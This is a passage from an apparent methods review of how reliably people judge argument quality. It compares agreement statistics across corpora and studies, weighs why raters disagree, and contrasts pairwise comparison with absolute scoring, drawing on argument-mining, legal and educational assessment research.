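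Experts can also agree because they share a shortcut, such as favoring longer texts. Wachsmuth and Werner found that longer texts tended to get higher scores in the Dagstuhl corpus. A model that used only length features, such as word and sentence counts, predicted the experts' average score for overall quality with an error of 0.36, slightly better than a model that used all eight types of feature. The experts may have been right to prefer longer posts, which have more room for reasons. But if they were partly rewarding length itself, that would raise their agreement without making the scores more valid. Wachsmuth and Werner say that the bias calls the validity of the scores into question.

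If scores only need to be reproducible, hiring more people can replace expertise. If α is taken as the reliability of a single rater, the averaging formula for ICC(1) implies that the average of five crowd workers is about as reproducible as one Dagstuhl expert, and the average of ten is clearly more reproducible (0.62 against the expert's 0.44). In GAQCorpus, the average of two crowd workers is enough to match one expert. These are estimates of how well a crowd's average would match that of another crowd of the same size. A bigger crowd wouldn't necessarily come closer to the experts, and on GAQCorpus's debate posts, averaging ten workers' scores barely brought them closer.

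## Why people disagree and which questions they agree on

A low α shows that raters disagreed, but researchers need other evidence to find out why. The three experts who scored the bottle text's effectiveness as 3, 1 and 2 may have differed for several reasons. One may have misread the text or entered the wrong number. The guidelines or the text may have been unclear, so that the experts were in effect answering different questions. One may mark more strictly than the others. Or they may hold different views about waste, companies and bans, so that the text really did persuade one expert more than another.

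Researchers can reduce some disagreement by deleting careless ratings, rewriting unclear instructions and adjusting for raters who score more strictly than others. But if people disagree because they are persuaded by different things, their disagreement is not an error that needs correcting.

*Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2017) found several of these causes in one set of labels. Three annotators judged whether paragraphs from student essays gave enough evidence for their claims, and Stab and Gurevych then examined the disagreements. Many of the claims contained a modal verb. The claim that too much television "can" harm communication abilities needs only one example, but annotators tended to overlook the "can" and mark such paragraphs as insufficient. The annotators would probably have admitted these mistakes. Other paragraphs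 were vague. One writer supported the claim that big cities offer "many opportunities" by mentioning jobs, nightlife and shopping, and whether that is enough depends on what "many" means. One annotator was also more lenient than the other two, mostly towards paragraphs with many premises.

### Telling the causes apart

A simple model of a score helps to show which evidence bears on which cause:

$$x_{ijt} = \mu + q_i + s_j + p_{ij} + e_{ijt}$$

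Here $x_{ijt}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives argument $i$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu$ is the average score. The term $q_i$ is how far above or below that average raters in general place the argument, and $s_j$ is how generous rater $j$ is across arguments. The term $p_{ij}$ is the rater's lasting reaction to this particular argument, and $e_{ijt}$ is whatever would be different on another occasion, such as a slip or a lapse of attention.

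Strictness is the easiest part of disagreement to estimate. If two people score the same arguments and one averages a point lower, a researcher can add a point to that person's scores. This is harder with crowd workers because they usually see different arguments, so a worker's low average may only mean that she got worse arguments.

To separate lasting personal reactions ($p_{ij}$) from noise ($e_{ijt}$), the same person must rate the same argument twice, ideally after forgetting the first score. Suppose that, after adjusting for strictness, two ratings of an argument correlate at 0.70 when they come from one person and at 0.30 when they come from different people. Then 30% of the variation in scores comes from quality as raters in general see it, 40% from lasting personal reactions and 30% from noise. If the same-person correlation were only 0.35, personal reactions would account for 5%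 and noise for 65%, leaving hardly any difference of opinion to study. The agreement figures for the Dagstuhl corpus and GAQCorpus compare different people, so they can't be used to separate personal reactions from noise.

Repeat ratings also can't separate values from misunderstandings. Someone who thinks "cogent" means "well written" will probably still think so next month.

Test questions with known answers catch careless raters best when they are about what a text says, because a rater who gets those wrong wasn't reading. If the question is about how good the text is, a rater who gives the "wrong" answer may have read it carefully and disagreed.

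Discussion after rating can reveal misreadings. The expert who missed the irony in the post about firing squads would presumably have changed the score once a colleague pointed it out. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project in which annotators marked propaganda techniques in news articles. Their agreement on γ, a measure that also accounts for where each marked passage starts and ends, was 0.26 when they worked separately and 0.60 after they reconciled their labels. The rise doesn't prove that the original differences were errors, since people also give way to a confident colleague or compromise to finish the job.

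A better test is whether people agree when they score new items alone after the discussion. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Better Together* with 15 people who had postgraduate training in the arts or humanities and experience of marking essays. The raters learned the criteria that US intelligence agencies use to assess their own reports, then scored sample reports and argued about their differences until they seemed to share an understanding of the criteria. Each of them then scored 64 new reports alone. The reliability of a single rater (ICC) was 0.366. Without an untrained group, the study couldn't measure whether the training helped, but much disagreement remained after it.

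*Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training* compared two groups of reviewers who check reports on people's capacity to work. Agreement was higher among reviewers with standardized training (κ = 0.39) than among those without it (κ = 0.12). This suggests that unclear standards caused some of the disagreement, but the two groups reviewed different reports, and the difference in percentage agreement (60% against 40%) was not statistically significant.

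Collecting many ratings per argument also helps show why people disagree. Scores of 3, 1 and 2 fit any explanation. If fifty people rate the bottle text and most scores are close to 2, the spread is probably noise. If the scores cluster at 1 and 3, there may be two camps, and the evidence for this is much stronger if the camps match another trait of the raters, such as their politics. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) applies a method from educational testing that estimates characteristics of people and arguments at the same time. The method needs several votes from each person, so the analysis included only audience members who had responded to at least ten debates.

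### Stance, politics and personality

Those debates came from debate.org, where two people argued in turns and readers voted. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 debates and 198,759 votes from the site, along with the political and religious views that users gave in their profiles. They selected political debates between a liberal and a conservative and tried to predict which debater each liberal or conservative voter would give more points.

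Always guessing the side that won more often was right 50.9% of the time. Guessing that people vote for the debater who shares their ideology was right 80.4% of the time. A model that used features of the language, such as rhetorical questions, politeness and links, was right 59.6% of the time. Any model that uses only the text must make the same prediction for every voter in a debate, and Durmus and Cardie calculated that even a perfect one could predict at most 75.4% of these votes correctly. Ideology therefore predicted the votes better than any analysis of the text could.

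This doesn't mean that four voters in five ignored the arguments. Voters could see the debaters' profiles, so some may have been rewarding a fellow liberal or conservative. They also chose which debates to vote on, and people with strong loyalties may have voted more. The gap between 80.4% and 59.6% exaggerates how much more beliefs matter than arguments, because counting rhetorical questions is a poor way to measure argument quality.

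Durmus and Cardie also looked at religious debates between people of different religious views, including only voters who had changed their minds. Shared beliefs still mattered in these debates, but much less. Guessing that the debater who shared the voter's religious views had convinced them was right 65.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for always guessing the side that won more often.

El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *Challenge or Empower*, removed one of these problems by hiding where the texts came from. They hired 12 liberals and 12 conservatives in the United States. Three liberals and three conservatives read each of 1,000 *New York Times* editorials, without the title or the newspaper's name, and said whether it had challenged their stance, reinforced it or had no effect. Agreement (α) was 0.32 among liberals and 0.29 among conservatives, but 0.16 for all six readers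 together. Liberals answered "reinforced" 65% of the time and "no effect" 24% of the time, compared with 46% and 43% for conservatives.

The wording of the question explains only part of the gap between the groups. If an editorial makes a good case for gun control, a supporter should say that it reinforced her stance and an opponent that it challenged his, so they would count as disagreeing even if it impressed them equally. El Baff and colleagues also calculated α for whether an editorial had any effect at all, which avoids this problem. The result was almost the same, at 0.30 and 0.32 within the groups and 0.17 overall. The exact values are somewhat uncertain, because El Baff and colleagues also report that only 83% of editorials had a majority among the three liberals on this two-way distinction, even though three people choosing between two answers always produce a majority.

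The evidence on personality is weaker. Lukin, Anand and colleagues (2017), in *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder*, gave 637 crowd workers a short personality test and asked for their views on issues such as abortion and the death penalty. In the main experiment, workers marked their stance on a slider, read a balanced summary, a factual exchange or an emotional exchange from an online forum, and marked their stance again. People who began near either end of the scale moved by 0.43 points on average, and people with more neutral views moved by 0.51. The difference is statistically significant but less than a tenth of a standard deviation. No group answered twice without reading anything, so some of the movement may be people failing to put the slider back in the same place.

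Lukin and colleagues then trained a model to predict whether a reader's change of stance would be low, medium or high, with each category equally common. For emotional arguments, adding the reader's personality scores raised accuracy only from 53% to 56%, although the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 0.44 to 0.56. F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.49 for factual arguments and from 0.51 to 0.52 for balanced summaries. El Baff and colleagues found that an editorial's effect correlated with the reader's extraversion (0.24) and openness (0.22), but they had only 24 readers, so a few unusual people could have produced these correlations.

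All three studies measured something close to effectiveness, namely who won, what moved people, or what strengthened their views. They give good reason to think that political beliefs cause real disagreement about effectiveness, but they don't show that liberals and conservatives would disagree about whether a given set of premises supports a given conclusion.

### Do narrower questions get higher agreement?

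If beliefs and private standards cause much of the disagreement about overall quality, raters might agree more on a narrow question about reasoning. Some evidence comes from studies of essay paragraphs, fallacies, intelligence reports and, recently, legal reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students judged how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reasoned about freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court asks whether the state interfered with free expression, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. The students saw the model's text next to the Court's own reasoning, said whether each of these four steps was present in the model's text, and scored the step's comprehensiveness from 1 to 5.

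| Question | Who rated what | Uncorrected agreement | Corrected agreement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there enough evidence for the claim? | 3 annotators, 433 essay paragraphs | 91% | κ 0.77 | Stab and Gurevych |
| Is this a personal attack? | 2 groups of 6 crowd workers, Reddit posts | not given | κ 0.79 | Helwe and colleagues |
| Is this particular fallacy present? | Reddit posts, one type of fallacy at a time | not given | κ 0.52 (0.38 to 0.64 by type) | Helwe and colleagues |
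| Which fallacy is this? | US political debates | not given | α 0.46 to 0.60 | Helwe and colleagues |
| How well does the report meet eight standards? | 15 raters, 64 intelligence-style reports | not given | ICC 0.37 for one rater | Marcoci and colleagues |
| Is this legal step present? | 3 law students, 240 steps | 97% | κ 0.14 | Raina and colleagues |
| How comprehensive is the step? | The same students | 87% within one point | α 0.09 | Raina and colleagues |

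The highest of these values are well above the α of 0.44 that the Dagstuhl experts reached for overall quality, and the lowest are below the agreement among crowd workers. Small gaps between rows mean little because the texts, raters and measures differ, but the range is wide enough to show that asking a narrow question doesn't guarantee agreement.

Sufficiency is the clearest case of agreement. Three annotators judged it in 433 paragraphs, with a reported agreement of 91.07%. That figure must be an average over pairs of annotators, because no whole number of paragraphs out of 433 gives it exactly. It implies that all three gave the same label to 375 paragraphs, or 87%. Sufficiency is one part of cogency, for which the Dagstuhl experts' α was 0.372.

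Stab and Gurevych had several advantages over the Dagstuhl project. They developed their guidelines on 64 paragraphs, and the annotators worked through another 20 together. Student essays are fairly uniform, and the annotators only had to answer yes or no. Both answers were common (34% of paragraphs in the finished corpus were insufficient). A yes/no format alone isn't enough to produce high agreement, since IBM's crowd workers also used one and their agreement was low.

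The sufficiency criterion is also close to a rule that people can apply without strong views about the topic. One essay claimed that tourism harms the natural habitats of destination countries and supported this with the damage to Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Stab and Gurevych count this argument as insufficient because a single example can't establish a general claim. Annotators can apply that rule without knowing anything about tourism or judging how strong the evidence is, so some of the high κ may reflect agreement about the rule.

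Marcoci and colleagues' raters complained about this, calling their task "box-ticking" because a report could earn marks for including something, such as headings that separated evidence from assumptions, even if it did so badly. The agencies use their standards to grade samples of real reports, with a four-point scale for each standard (National Intelligence University, 2024). The standards include source credibility, uncertainty, alternative explanations and logical argumentation, and the rating guide describes what a report must do to reach each level. Even so, a single rater's reliability on the separate criteria was only poor to fair. Raters had trouble telling "fair" from "good", and some criteria combined several qualities.

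Dropping a poor criterion can improve reliability about as much as doubling the number of raters. Raters judged reports on eight criteria, including whether they used "effective visual information where appropriate", which had little to do with reasoning in these reports. With all eight criteria, the average of three raters had an ICC of 0.608. Without the one about visuals, it was 0.759, almost as high as the 0.768 that six raters would have reached using all eight.

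Asking for finer fallacy labels can lower agreement. Agreement on personal attacks was among the highest in the table (κ = 0.79), but it was low when the same project tried to distinguish types of personal attack, such as accusing an opponent of hypocrisy or of guilt by association. Cohen's κ compares only two sets of labels, so the 0.79 probably reflects the pooled verdicts of two groups of six people, and agreement between individuals would probably be lower.

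The legal ratings had 97% agreement but a κ of only 0.14. Raina and colleagues attribute this to skewed labels. Nearly every step was present and most scores were 4 or 5, and such skew can make κ and α low even when raters usually agree. That is part of the explanation, but their figures also show a real disagreement. The students made 720 yes/no judgments, three for each step, and the published averages imply that only 13 of these were "absent". They disagreed about 11 steps, so nine steps must have had one "absent" vote and two must have had two. The three students therefore never all agreed that a step was missing. They agreed that GPT-5.4 usually followed the Court's test, but not on where it had failed to. These labels would be little help in finding gaps in legal reasoning.

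The students' average scores were more useful than their scores for individual steps, which had an α of only 0.09. All three students' averages ranked the three sets of instructions given to GPT-5.4 in the same order. The study included few bad steps, so it doesn't show whether the students would agree about steps of very different quality.

People therefore seem to agree most on narrow questions when the guidelines settle the borderline cases and the material contains many good and many bad examples. The sufficiency study met both conditions better than the others. Its remaining disagreements were largely about words such as "can" and "many", which better guidelines could have covered.

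### Is there one correct label?

Most projects merge their raters' answers into a single label by majority vote, averaging or discussion. Perspectivists, including Romberg and colleagues, want researchers to keep every rater's label and build models that can represent different points of view.

A merged label can misrepresent the people behind it. If half of all readers find an argument very persuasive and the other half find it useless, an average score of 2 out of 3 matches neither group's view. A majority vote is worse for small groups, whose views can disappear from the data altogether. Romberg and colleagues add that a minority view may later become the majority view. Researchers who keep individual labels can still average them later, but they can't recover those labels from an average. Only 24 of the 103 datasets Romberg and colleagues found have kept individual labels.

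Helwe and colleagues extend the case to logic. In one of their examples, someone argues that a candidate who won the last New Hampshire primary will therefore win the next one. An annotator could call this false causality, because the first win doesn't cause the second. Another could call it causal oversimplification, because a previous win does bring some advantage but other things matter too. Both labels are equally defensible, so if the annotators agreed to use only one, software tested on the dataset would lose marks for giving the other.

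Some disagreement comes from mistakes rather than differences in perspective. If an annotator overlooks the word "can" in an argument, a model trained on the resulting label will learn the mistake. Romberg and colleagues accept that anyone who keeps individual labels must separate errors from valid differences, and say that methods for doing this are still at an early stage. They also infer that judgments of argument quality are highly subjective from the low agreement among the Dagstuhl experts, who helped develop the criteria. Low agreement alone doesn't show this, because noise and unclear criteria would also lower agreement. When three members of Romberg's team sorted a sample of papers into the team's own categories of argument quality, they disagreed about where fallacies belonged and responded by improving the guidelines.

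A deeper objection is that some faults in reasoning don't depend on the audience. Stab and Gurevych take this view from the philosophers Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, who hold that an argument's logical quality is independent of its style, its author's reputation and its emotional appeal, though these can hide a bad inference. Helwe and colleagues give the example "We know God exists because he made everything." Many believers might like this argument, but it assumes what it sets out to prove. If 80% of surveyed readers judged it logically sound, the sensible conclusion would be that they had missed the circularity.

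Perspectivists can reply that few real arguments are so clear-cut. Readers also fill in unstated premises differently. Helwe and colleagues mention the slogan "Are you for America? Vote for me", which is a false dilemma only if the reader takes it to imply that everyone else is against America. Readers must also judge how rude a remark has to be to count as a personal attack.

But some of the differences that Helwe and colleagues call legitimate look more like differences in knowledge. They imagine two people reading a warning that anyone who doesn't use disinfectant will catch Covid-19. One finds it plausible. The other believes the disease doesn't spread through contaminated surfaces and calls the warning an appeal to fear. If the second reader is right about the disease, the two assessments aren't equally good, and the first reader would probably change their mind after learning the facts.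 Asking raters for their reasons would help to separate such cases from cases like the slogan, where both readers could know all the facts and still disagree.

Helwe and colleagues' own labeling scheme is a compromise between the two positions. Each passage gets a set of acceptable labels, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches one of them. If the set includes "no fallacy", a model isn't penalized for leaving the passage unmarked. Deciding which labels belong in the set is difficult. One option they suggest is to combine the labels of several independent annotators, but unless someone checks those labels first, a label from an annotator who overlooked the word "can" becomes an acceptable answer.

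## Scoring one argument compared with choosing between two

A strict rater and a generous one can disagree about every score and still agree about which argument is better. Pairwise judgments should therefore produce higher agreement than absolute ratings. They do in the best-known dataset with both kinds of label, where the average κ was 0.42 for pairwise judgments and 0.10 for absolute ratings. It's unclear how much of that gap comes from the format, because the two tasks also differed in other ways.

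### Why comparing should be easier

The model of a score in the previous section shows what a comparison removes. If rater $j$ scores arguments 1 and 2, the difference between the scores is

$$x_{1j} - x_{2j} = (q_1 - q_2) + (p_{1j} - p_{2j}) + (e_{1j} - e_{2j})$$

When a rater chooses between two arguments, their strictness affects both equally, so it cancels out. The rater also doesn't need to decide what a score of 2 means. If both arguments are on the same side, part of the personal reaction $p$ cancels too, since a supporter of the bottle ban may judge every argument for it leniently.

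Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, give an example from a debate about compulsory physical education. One post says that 112,000 people have died from lack of physical activity and that people are becoming obese. Another says that some children, especially rich ones, don't understand anything else. It's hard to say how convincing the first post is on its own, but four of five crowd workers found it more convincing than the second. The fifth called them equal because neither cited evidence.

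Subtraction doesn't remove a rater's reaction to one particular argument, or lapses in attention. If all raters were equally strict and the pairs were random, choosing would be no more reliable than scoring. Any further benefit has to come from comparing itself, for instance because a second argument gives the rater a reference point. *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks* describes this as an open dispute in education research. Advocates of comparison hold that people are better at relative than absolute judgments, but its good results could have other explanations.

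### What comparisons cost

A set of $n$ arguments contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10 arguments make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. The arguments in the dataset with both kinds of label form about 1.26 million pairs on the same side of the same issue. Annotators labeled about 14,000 of these pairs, or roughly 1%.

Instead of comparing every pair, researchers can compare each argument with a sample of ten or twenty others, or use a sorting procedure. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) tested a procedure that compares each new argument with one near the middle of the ranking so far, then with one near the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on until it finds the right place. For 100 arguments, this takes roughly 550 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. They found that the procedure saved many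 comparisons with little loss of accuracy. However, it depends on transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. One early mistake can also put an argument in the wrong half of the ranking.

A choice also doesn't show whether either argument is good. Crowd workers had compared posts and labelled them with reasons for their choices, and Wachsmuth and colleagues looked up the Dagstuhl experts' scores for those posts. Posts that won because they "make you think" averaged 1.50 out of 3 for overall quality, slightly below the 1.55 average for posts that lost because they had no credible evidence. If one argument has better evidence and the other answers more objections, the choice also doesn't show how the rater weighed those strengths.

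### Two sets of labels for the same arguments

The 0.10 and 0.42 come from labels collected for *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019). The IBM team gathered 6,257 arguments of 8 to 36 words from debate club members and visitors to its events. The arguments supported 22 positions, such as banning or allowing the sale of violent video games to minors. Between 15 and 17 crowd workers judged each argument or pair.

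| | One argument | Two arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would you recommend that a friend use this argument as it stands in a speech? | Which argument would most people prefer? |
| What raters saw | All 6,257 arguments | About 14,000 pairs, similar in length and at least 0.2 apart in score |
| Test questions | Which side is the argument on? | Which argument is better? |
| Whom the researchers excluded | Raters who failed the test questions, disagreed with others about the side, or said yes at least 80% of the time | Raters who failed the test questions or had an average κ below 0.15 with other raters on this task |
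| Average κ for quality | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between repeat measurements | 0.53 | 0.81 |

An argument's score is the share of raters who said yes, from 0 to 1. The κ for these yes/no answers is 0.10, close to the 0.12 in a larger IBM corpus that Gretz and colleagues published in 2020.

The two κ values differ partly because Toledo and colleagues chose pairs in which one argument was likely to win. Raters might well split evenly between an argument that 60% of raters would recommend and one that 55% would, but the minimum gap of 0.2 excluded such pairs. The yes/no task included every argument, including middling ones.

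The researchers also excluded raters from the pair task for disagreeing with their peers about quality, which they didn't do in the yes/no task. A rater with average agreement in the yes/no task would have failed the same cut-off of 0.15. The test questions had a similar effect. At least a fifth of each rater's judgments were on test questions, and raters got an alert whenever they gave a wrong answer. In the pair task, the "right" answer was first the argument with a much higher score and later the one that at least 90% of raters had preferred, so raters learned from the alerts what the majority liked. The alerts in the yes/no task only corrected mistakes about which side an argument was on.

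The wording of the question also matters. A rater who likes an unusual argument can say she would recommend it to a friend, but if she is asked which of two arguments most people would prefer, she should choose the other one if she thinks most people would. Raters have less room for legitimate disagreement when they are all predicting the same majority than when they are making their own recommendations.

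The gap also looks larger in κ than in percentage agreement. When the two answers are equally common, a κ of 0.42 means two raters agree on 71% of pairs. If raters said yes to 60% to 70% of the single arguments, a κ of 0.10 would mean they agreed on about 57% to 62% of them.

Selecting the pairs and removing differences in raters' strictness probably don't explain most of the gap. In a simple model, raters say yes when their impression of an argument passes their personal threshold. Even if half of the raters said yes to 70% of arguments and the other half to 30%, removing that difference and selecting pairs at least 0.2 apart would raise κ from 0.10 to somewhat less than 0.2. The rest must come from the wording, the alerts, the exclusion of raters or a real benefit of comparing, and these data can't separate their effects.

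### Repeat measurements and transitivity

The repeat correlations of 0.81 and 0.53 are not a fair comparison either. Toledo and colleagues had a crowd relabel 500 of the pairs a few months later, and correlated the share of votes for the first argument in the two rounds. All 500 came from pairs on which at least 70% of raters had agreed on the winner, and the pairs had about 16 votes each in the first round. For single arguments, they split the existing votes on 1,154 arguments into two halves, some of which had as few as seven votes.

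By the usual averaging formula, a correlation of 0.53 with seven votes in each half would rise to about 0.72 with 16. The pair task's 0.81 is still about 0.09 higher, but choosing pairs with clear winners probably raised it. The pair task's test was also harder in one respect, because the second round took place months later and the crowd may have changed.

Toledo and colleagues also checked whether the argument with the higher score won the direct comparison. It did in 75% of pairs, and in 84.3% of pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5. The second figure would probably be higher if both questions measured the same thing. With about eleven votes per argument, chance is unlikely to have reversed the true order of two arguments recommended by 80% and 25% of raters. Yet the majority preferred the lower-scoring argument in about one in six pairs with gaps this large.

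One likely reason is that the yes/no question was about using the argument as it stands. In one pair, raters preferred an argument that fossil fuels cause acid rain, although it contained misspellings such as "maks" and "wors". A rater might think most people would find this the better argument but hesitate to recommend it for a speech until the spelling was corrected.

The pairwise choices were very consistent. Of 892 groups of three arguments in which raters had compared every pair, 96.2% were transitive. Random choices would make 75% transitive, because only two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. The selection of pairs also made consistency more likely, since every two arguments in a group had to be at least 0.2 apart, which put the best and worst at least 0.4 apart.

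Even so, 96.2% is impressive. If raters had gone against the order of the scores at random, as often as they did overall, roughly 15% of the groups would have been circular instead of 3.8%. So when raters departed from the scores, they must mostly have followed some other stable order. That order need not have been based on quality, since raters who always picked the more formal argument would also make perfectly transitive choices.

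### Convincingness in online debates

The Dagstuhl posts came from Habernal and Gurevych's corpus, which has no absolute ratings but does include pairs of posts close in quality. Habernal and Gurevych took 25 to 35 posts from each side of 16 debates and made every possible pair within each side, 16,927 in all. Five workers judged each pair. They could call the posts equally convincing, and they had to give a reason for their answer.

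Habernal and Gurevych didn't report κ or α, because researchers had questioned whether these measures suit crowdsourcing. Instead, they estimated human performance in a pilot study by comparing the best available worker's label for each pair with the final label, and got an accuracy of 93.5%. This is weak evidence of how often two people agree, because the software that ranked the workers also estimated the final labels from their votes, so the best worker was almost bound to match them.

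The test of transitivity is more informative. Habernal and Gurevych treated each preference as an arrow from the better post to the worse one. They added the arrows one at a time, starting with the labels they trusted most, and left out any arrow that completed a cycle. Each side of a debate had about 529 pairs, and they had already discarded 26 of these as unreliable. When they also left out the 103 ties, only 35 of the remaining 400 or so pairs (9%) created cycles. When they kept the ties and treated tied posts as one, 132 of about 503 pairs (26%) created cycles.

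They concluded that people find it easier to be consistent when picking the better of two posts than when calling the two equal. But a tie often means only that the difference was too small to notice. Someone may be unable to tell A from B or B from C and still see that A is better than C, because two small differences add up to a noticeable one. Ties can therefore create circles even when every judgment is careful.

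Workers may also have used length as a shortcut. Toledo and colleagues found that always picking the longer post matched 76% of the labels in a filtered version of this corpus. The same rule matched 55% in their own pairs, which they had chosen to be similar in length. The preference for longer posts may be partly justified, as with the Dagstuhl experts' higher scores for them, but much of the corpus's consistency could come from something other than the reasoning in the posts.

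### Do the winners have better reasoning?

For 736 pairs of posts from this corpus, Wachsmuth and colleagues had both the crowd's preference and the experts' separate scores for each post. They calculated Kendall's τ, which here measures how much more often the preferred post had the higher score than the lower score. It was 0.64 for overall quality, the highest of the fifteen dimensions. If tied scores are left out, a τ of 0.64 means the preferred post had the higher score about 82% of the time, similar to the results of Toledo and colleagues.

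The other values don't support the suspicion that the crowd had really judged effectiveness. Its preferences matched effectiveness no better than they matched logic, since τ was 0.59 for both effectiveness and cogency. τ was slightly higher for reasonableness (0.63) and lowest for emotional appeal (0.38) and clarity (0.44). This may be because the workers judged quality in general, or because the experts' scores for the three main dimensions were so similar.

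Other people's ratings are a limited check on a rater's judgments, because crowds and experts may share the same biases. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues used 279 explanations that teams wrote for their answers to problems with correct answers, such as logic puzzles, probability questions and estimating the number of sweets in a jar. Raters saw two explanations for the same problem and chose the better-justified one. When one team's answer was more accurate, novices chose that team's explanation 62.2% of the time, and people with expertise in judging reasoning chose it 74.4% of the time.

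Two novices agreed on 70.6% of pairs, and two experts agreed on 81%. If two people each picked the more accurate answer 62.2% of the time, and their choices were otherwise independent, they would agree on only 53% of pairs. The novices must therefore have shared other preferences, such as for clear writing. These preferences weren't necessarily mistakes, since a team can reason well and still get the wrong answer. The novices also had to choose between explanations of equally accurate answers. The study had no absolute ratings, so it can't show whether raters who scored the explanations separately would have done worse.

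### Three ways to rate student texts

In *Assessing the Quality of Argumentative Texts*, Landrieu, De Smedt and colleagues (2022) applied both formats to 130 texts by Belgian secondary school students about zoos or voting at 16. In the pairwise task, 132 university students each compared 20 pairs. In the holistic task, a researcher and a language teacher scored each text from 0 to 10 on general impression. In the analytic task, the same two people awarded points for specific elements, such as a counterclaim and a rebuttal.

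The reliabilities were 0.83 for pairwise scores, 0.48 for holistic scores and 0.98 for analytic scores. The first two figures do not show that choosing is more reliable than giving an overall score, because the 0.83 applies to scores based on an average of 16.6 comparisons per text, while the 0.48 comes from two people who both scored 31 of the texts. If 0.48 is the reliability of a single rater, the average of 17 such raters would have a reliability of about 0.94. The 0.98 for analytic scores mostly shows that two people can agree on whether a text contains a rebuttal.

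The three methods ranked the texts quite differently. Pairwise scores correlated at 0.48 with holistic scores and at 0.30 with analytic scores. Noise may explain much of the disagreement with holistic scores, since Landrieu and colleagues estimate that the correlation would be about 0.8 if both methods were perfectly reliable. The same correction raises the correlation with analytic scores only to 0.34, so the students probably judged something other than the qualities on the checklist.

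Text length explained 28.9% of the variation in pairwise scores, 8.7% in holistic scores and 2.6% in analytic scores. Landrieu and colleagues suggest that length is the first difference people notice between two texts on a screen. Part of the gap between pairwise and holistic scores arises because the holistic scores were noisier, which weakens any measured relationship with length. Correcting for this noise gives roughly 35% for pairwise scores and 18% for holistic scores, still a clear difference. But the pairwise raters were students, while the holistic and analytic raters were a researcher and a teacher, so the difference may come from the raters rather than the format.

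### More judgments or better judgments?

Education researchers have studied this question more carefully, though mostly with general writing rather than arguments. In comparative judgement, examiners repeatedly choose the better of two essays, and a statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry, turns their choices into scores. These scores often do better than ordinary marks, but they combine many opinions, while an ordinary mark usually comes from one examiner.

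Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), separated the two effects. They had 150 exam essays, each marked by 17 examiners, and comparisons of the same essays by 16 others. For every real comparison, they looked up the marks that one of the 17 examiners had given the two essays and counted the higher mark as a win. If the marks were equal, they picked a winner at random. These pseudo-comparisons covered the same pairs with the same number of judgments, but came from marks given to one essay at a time.

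They then measured how well each set of scores predicted the students' results in other English assessments. Scores from real comparisons correlated with those results at 0.572 and 0.611, and scores from pseudo-comparisons at 0.562 and 0.650, so placing two essays side by side gave no visible advantage. One examiner's raw marks did worse, at 0.482 and 0.540. Adjusting for each examiner's average and spread raised the correlations to 0.512 and 0.576, which closed between a third and a half of the gap with the comparisons.

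This is the best evidence against a large benefit from comparing, but with about 120 students in each correlation, the study couldn't rule out a modest difference. The markers also had a detailed mark scheme, which gave them a shared standard that crowd workers scoring arguments from 1 to 5 don't have, so comparison might help more when the scale is vague.

The statistical model doesn't seem to be essential either. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* (Jones, 2025) reanalysed published studies using raw scores from the comparisons. Raw scores lowered reliability and validity in only about a fifth of cases. This suggests the modelling often adds little, but it doesn't conflict with Benton and Gallacher's finding that pseudo-comparisons work as well as real ones.

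Benton and Gallacher found that essays of different lengths fared about the same whether examiners marked or compared them, which doesn't support the idea that comparing changes the effect of length. All of their judges were experienced examiners. This fits the idea that Landrieu and colleagues found a stronger preference for long texts because their judges were students, not because of the judging format.

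Each comparison is quick, but the method needs many of them. In the most recent test, *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026), 15 examiners chose between exam essays. Ten of them also scored essays with a simplified scheme, from 0 to 6 for content and 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. A choice took 3.65 minutes on average, and a simplified score took 3.13.

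| Method | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with marks on another essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simple scores per essay | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Four comparisons per essay | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Three simple scores per essay | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Six comparisons per essay | 183 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Ten comparisons per essay | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Simple scores did better for a given amount of time. One reason is that a score contains more information than a choice. An examiner who gives two essays an 8 and a 3 has shown which is better and by how much. Walland and Benton used different essays for each method so that familiarity wouldn't speed up the examiners. They also calculated reliability differently for scores and choices, so the reliability column allows only a rough comparison. The differences between methods in the last column were not statistically significant.

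### When the software chooses the pairs

Adaptive comparative judgement tries to save time by pairing essays that seem close in quality, since comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one adds little information. The software updates its estimates of quality as judges choose, and uses them to select the next pairs. Advocates reported very high reliabilities, but these turned out to be misleading.

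The usual measure of reliability is scale separation reliability, the share of the spread in estimated scores that isn't due to estimation error. Choosing pairs based on earlier results can inflate it. Suppose an average essay wins its first few comparisons by luck. The software then pairs it mostly with other high-scoring essays, so it gets few of the comparisons with weaker essays that would reveal the mistake. The gap between the scores of lucky and unlucky essays can grow in this way, and the formula counts the resulting spread as real differences in quality. Tom Bramley's simulations, summarised in *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, produced reliabilities above 0.8 even from random data.

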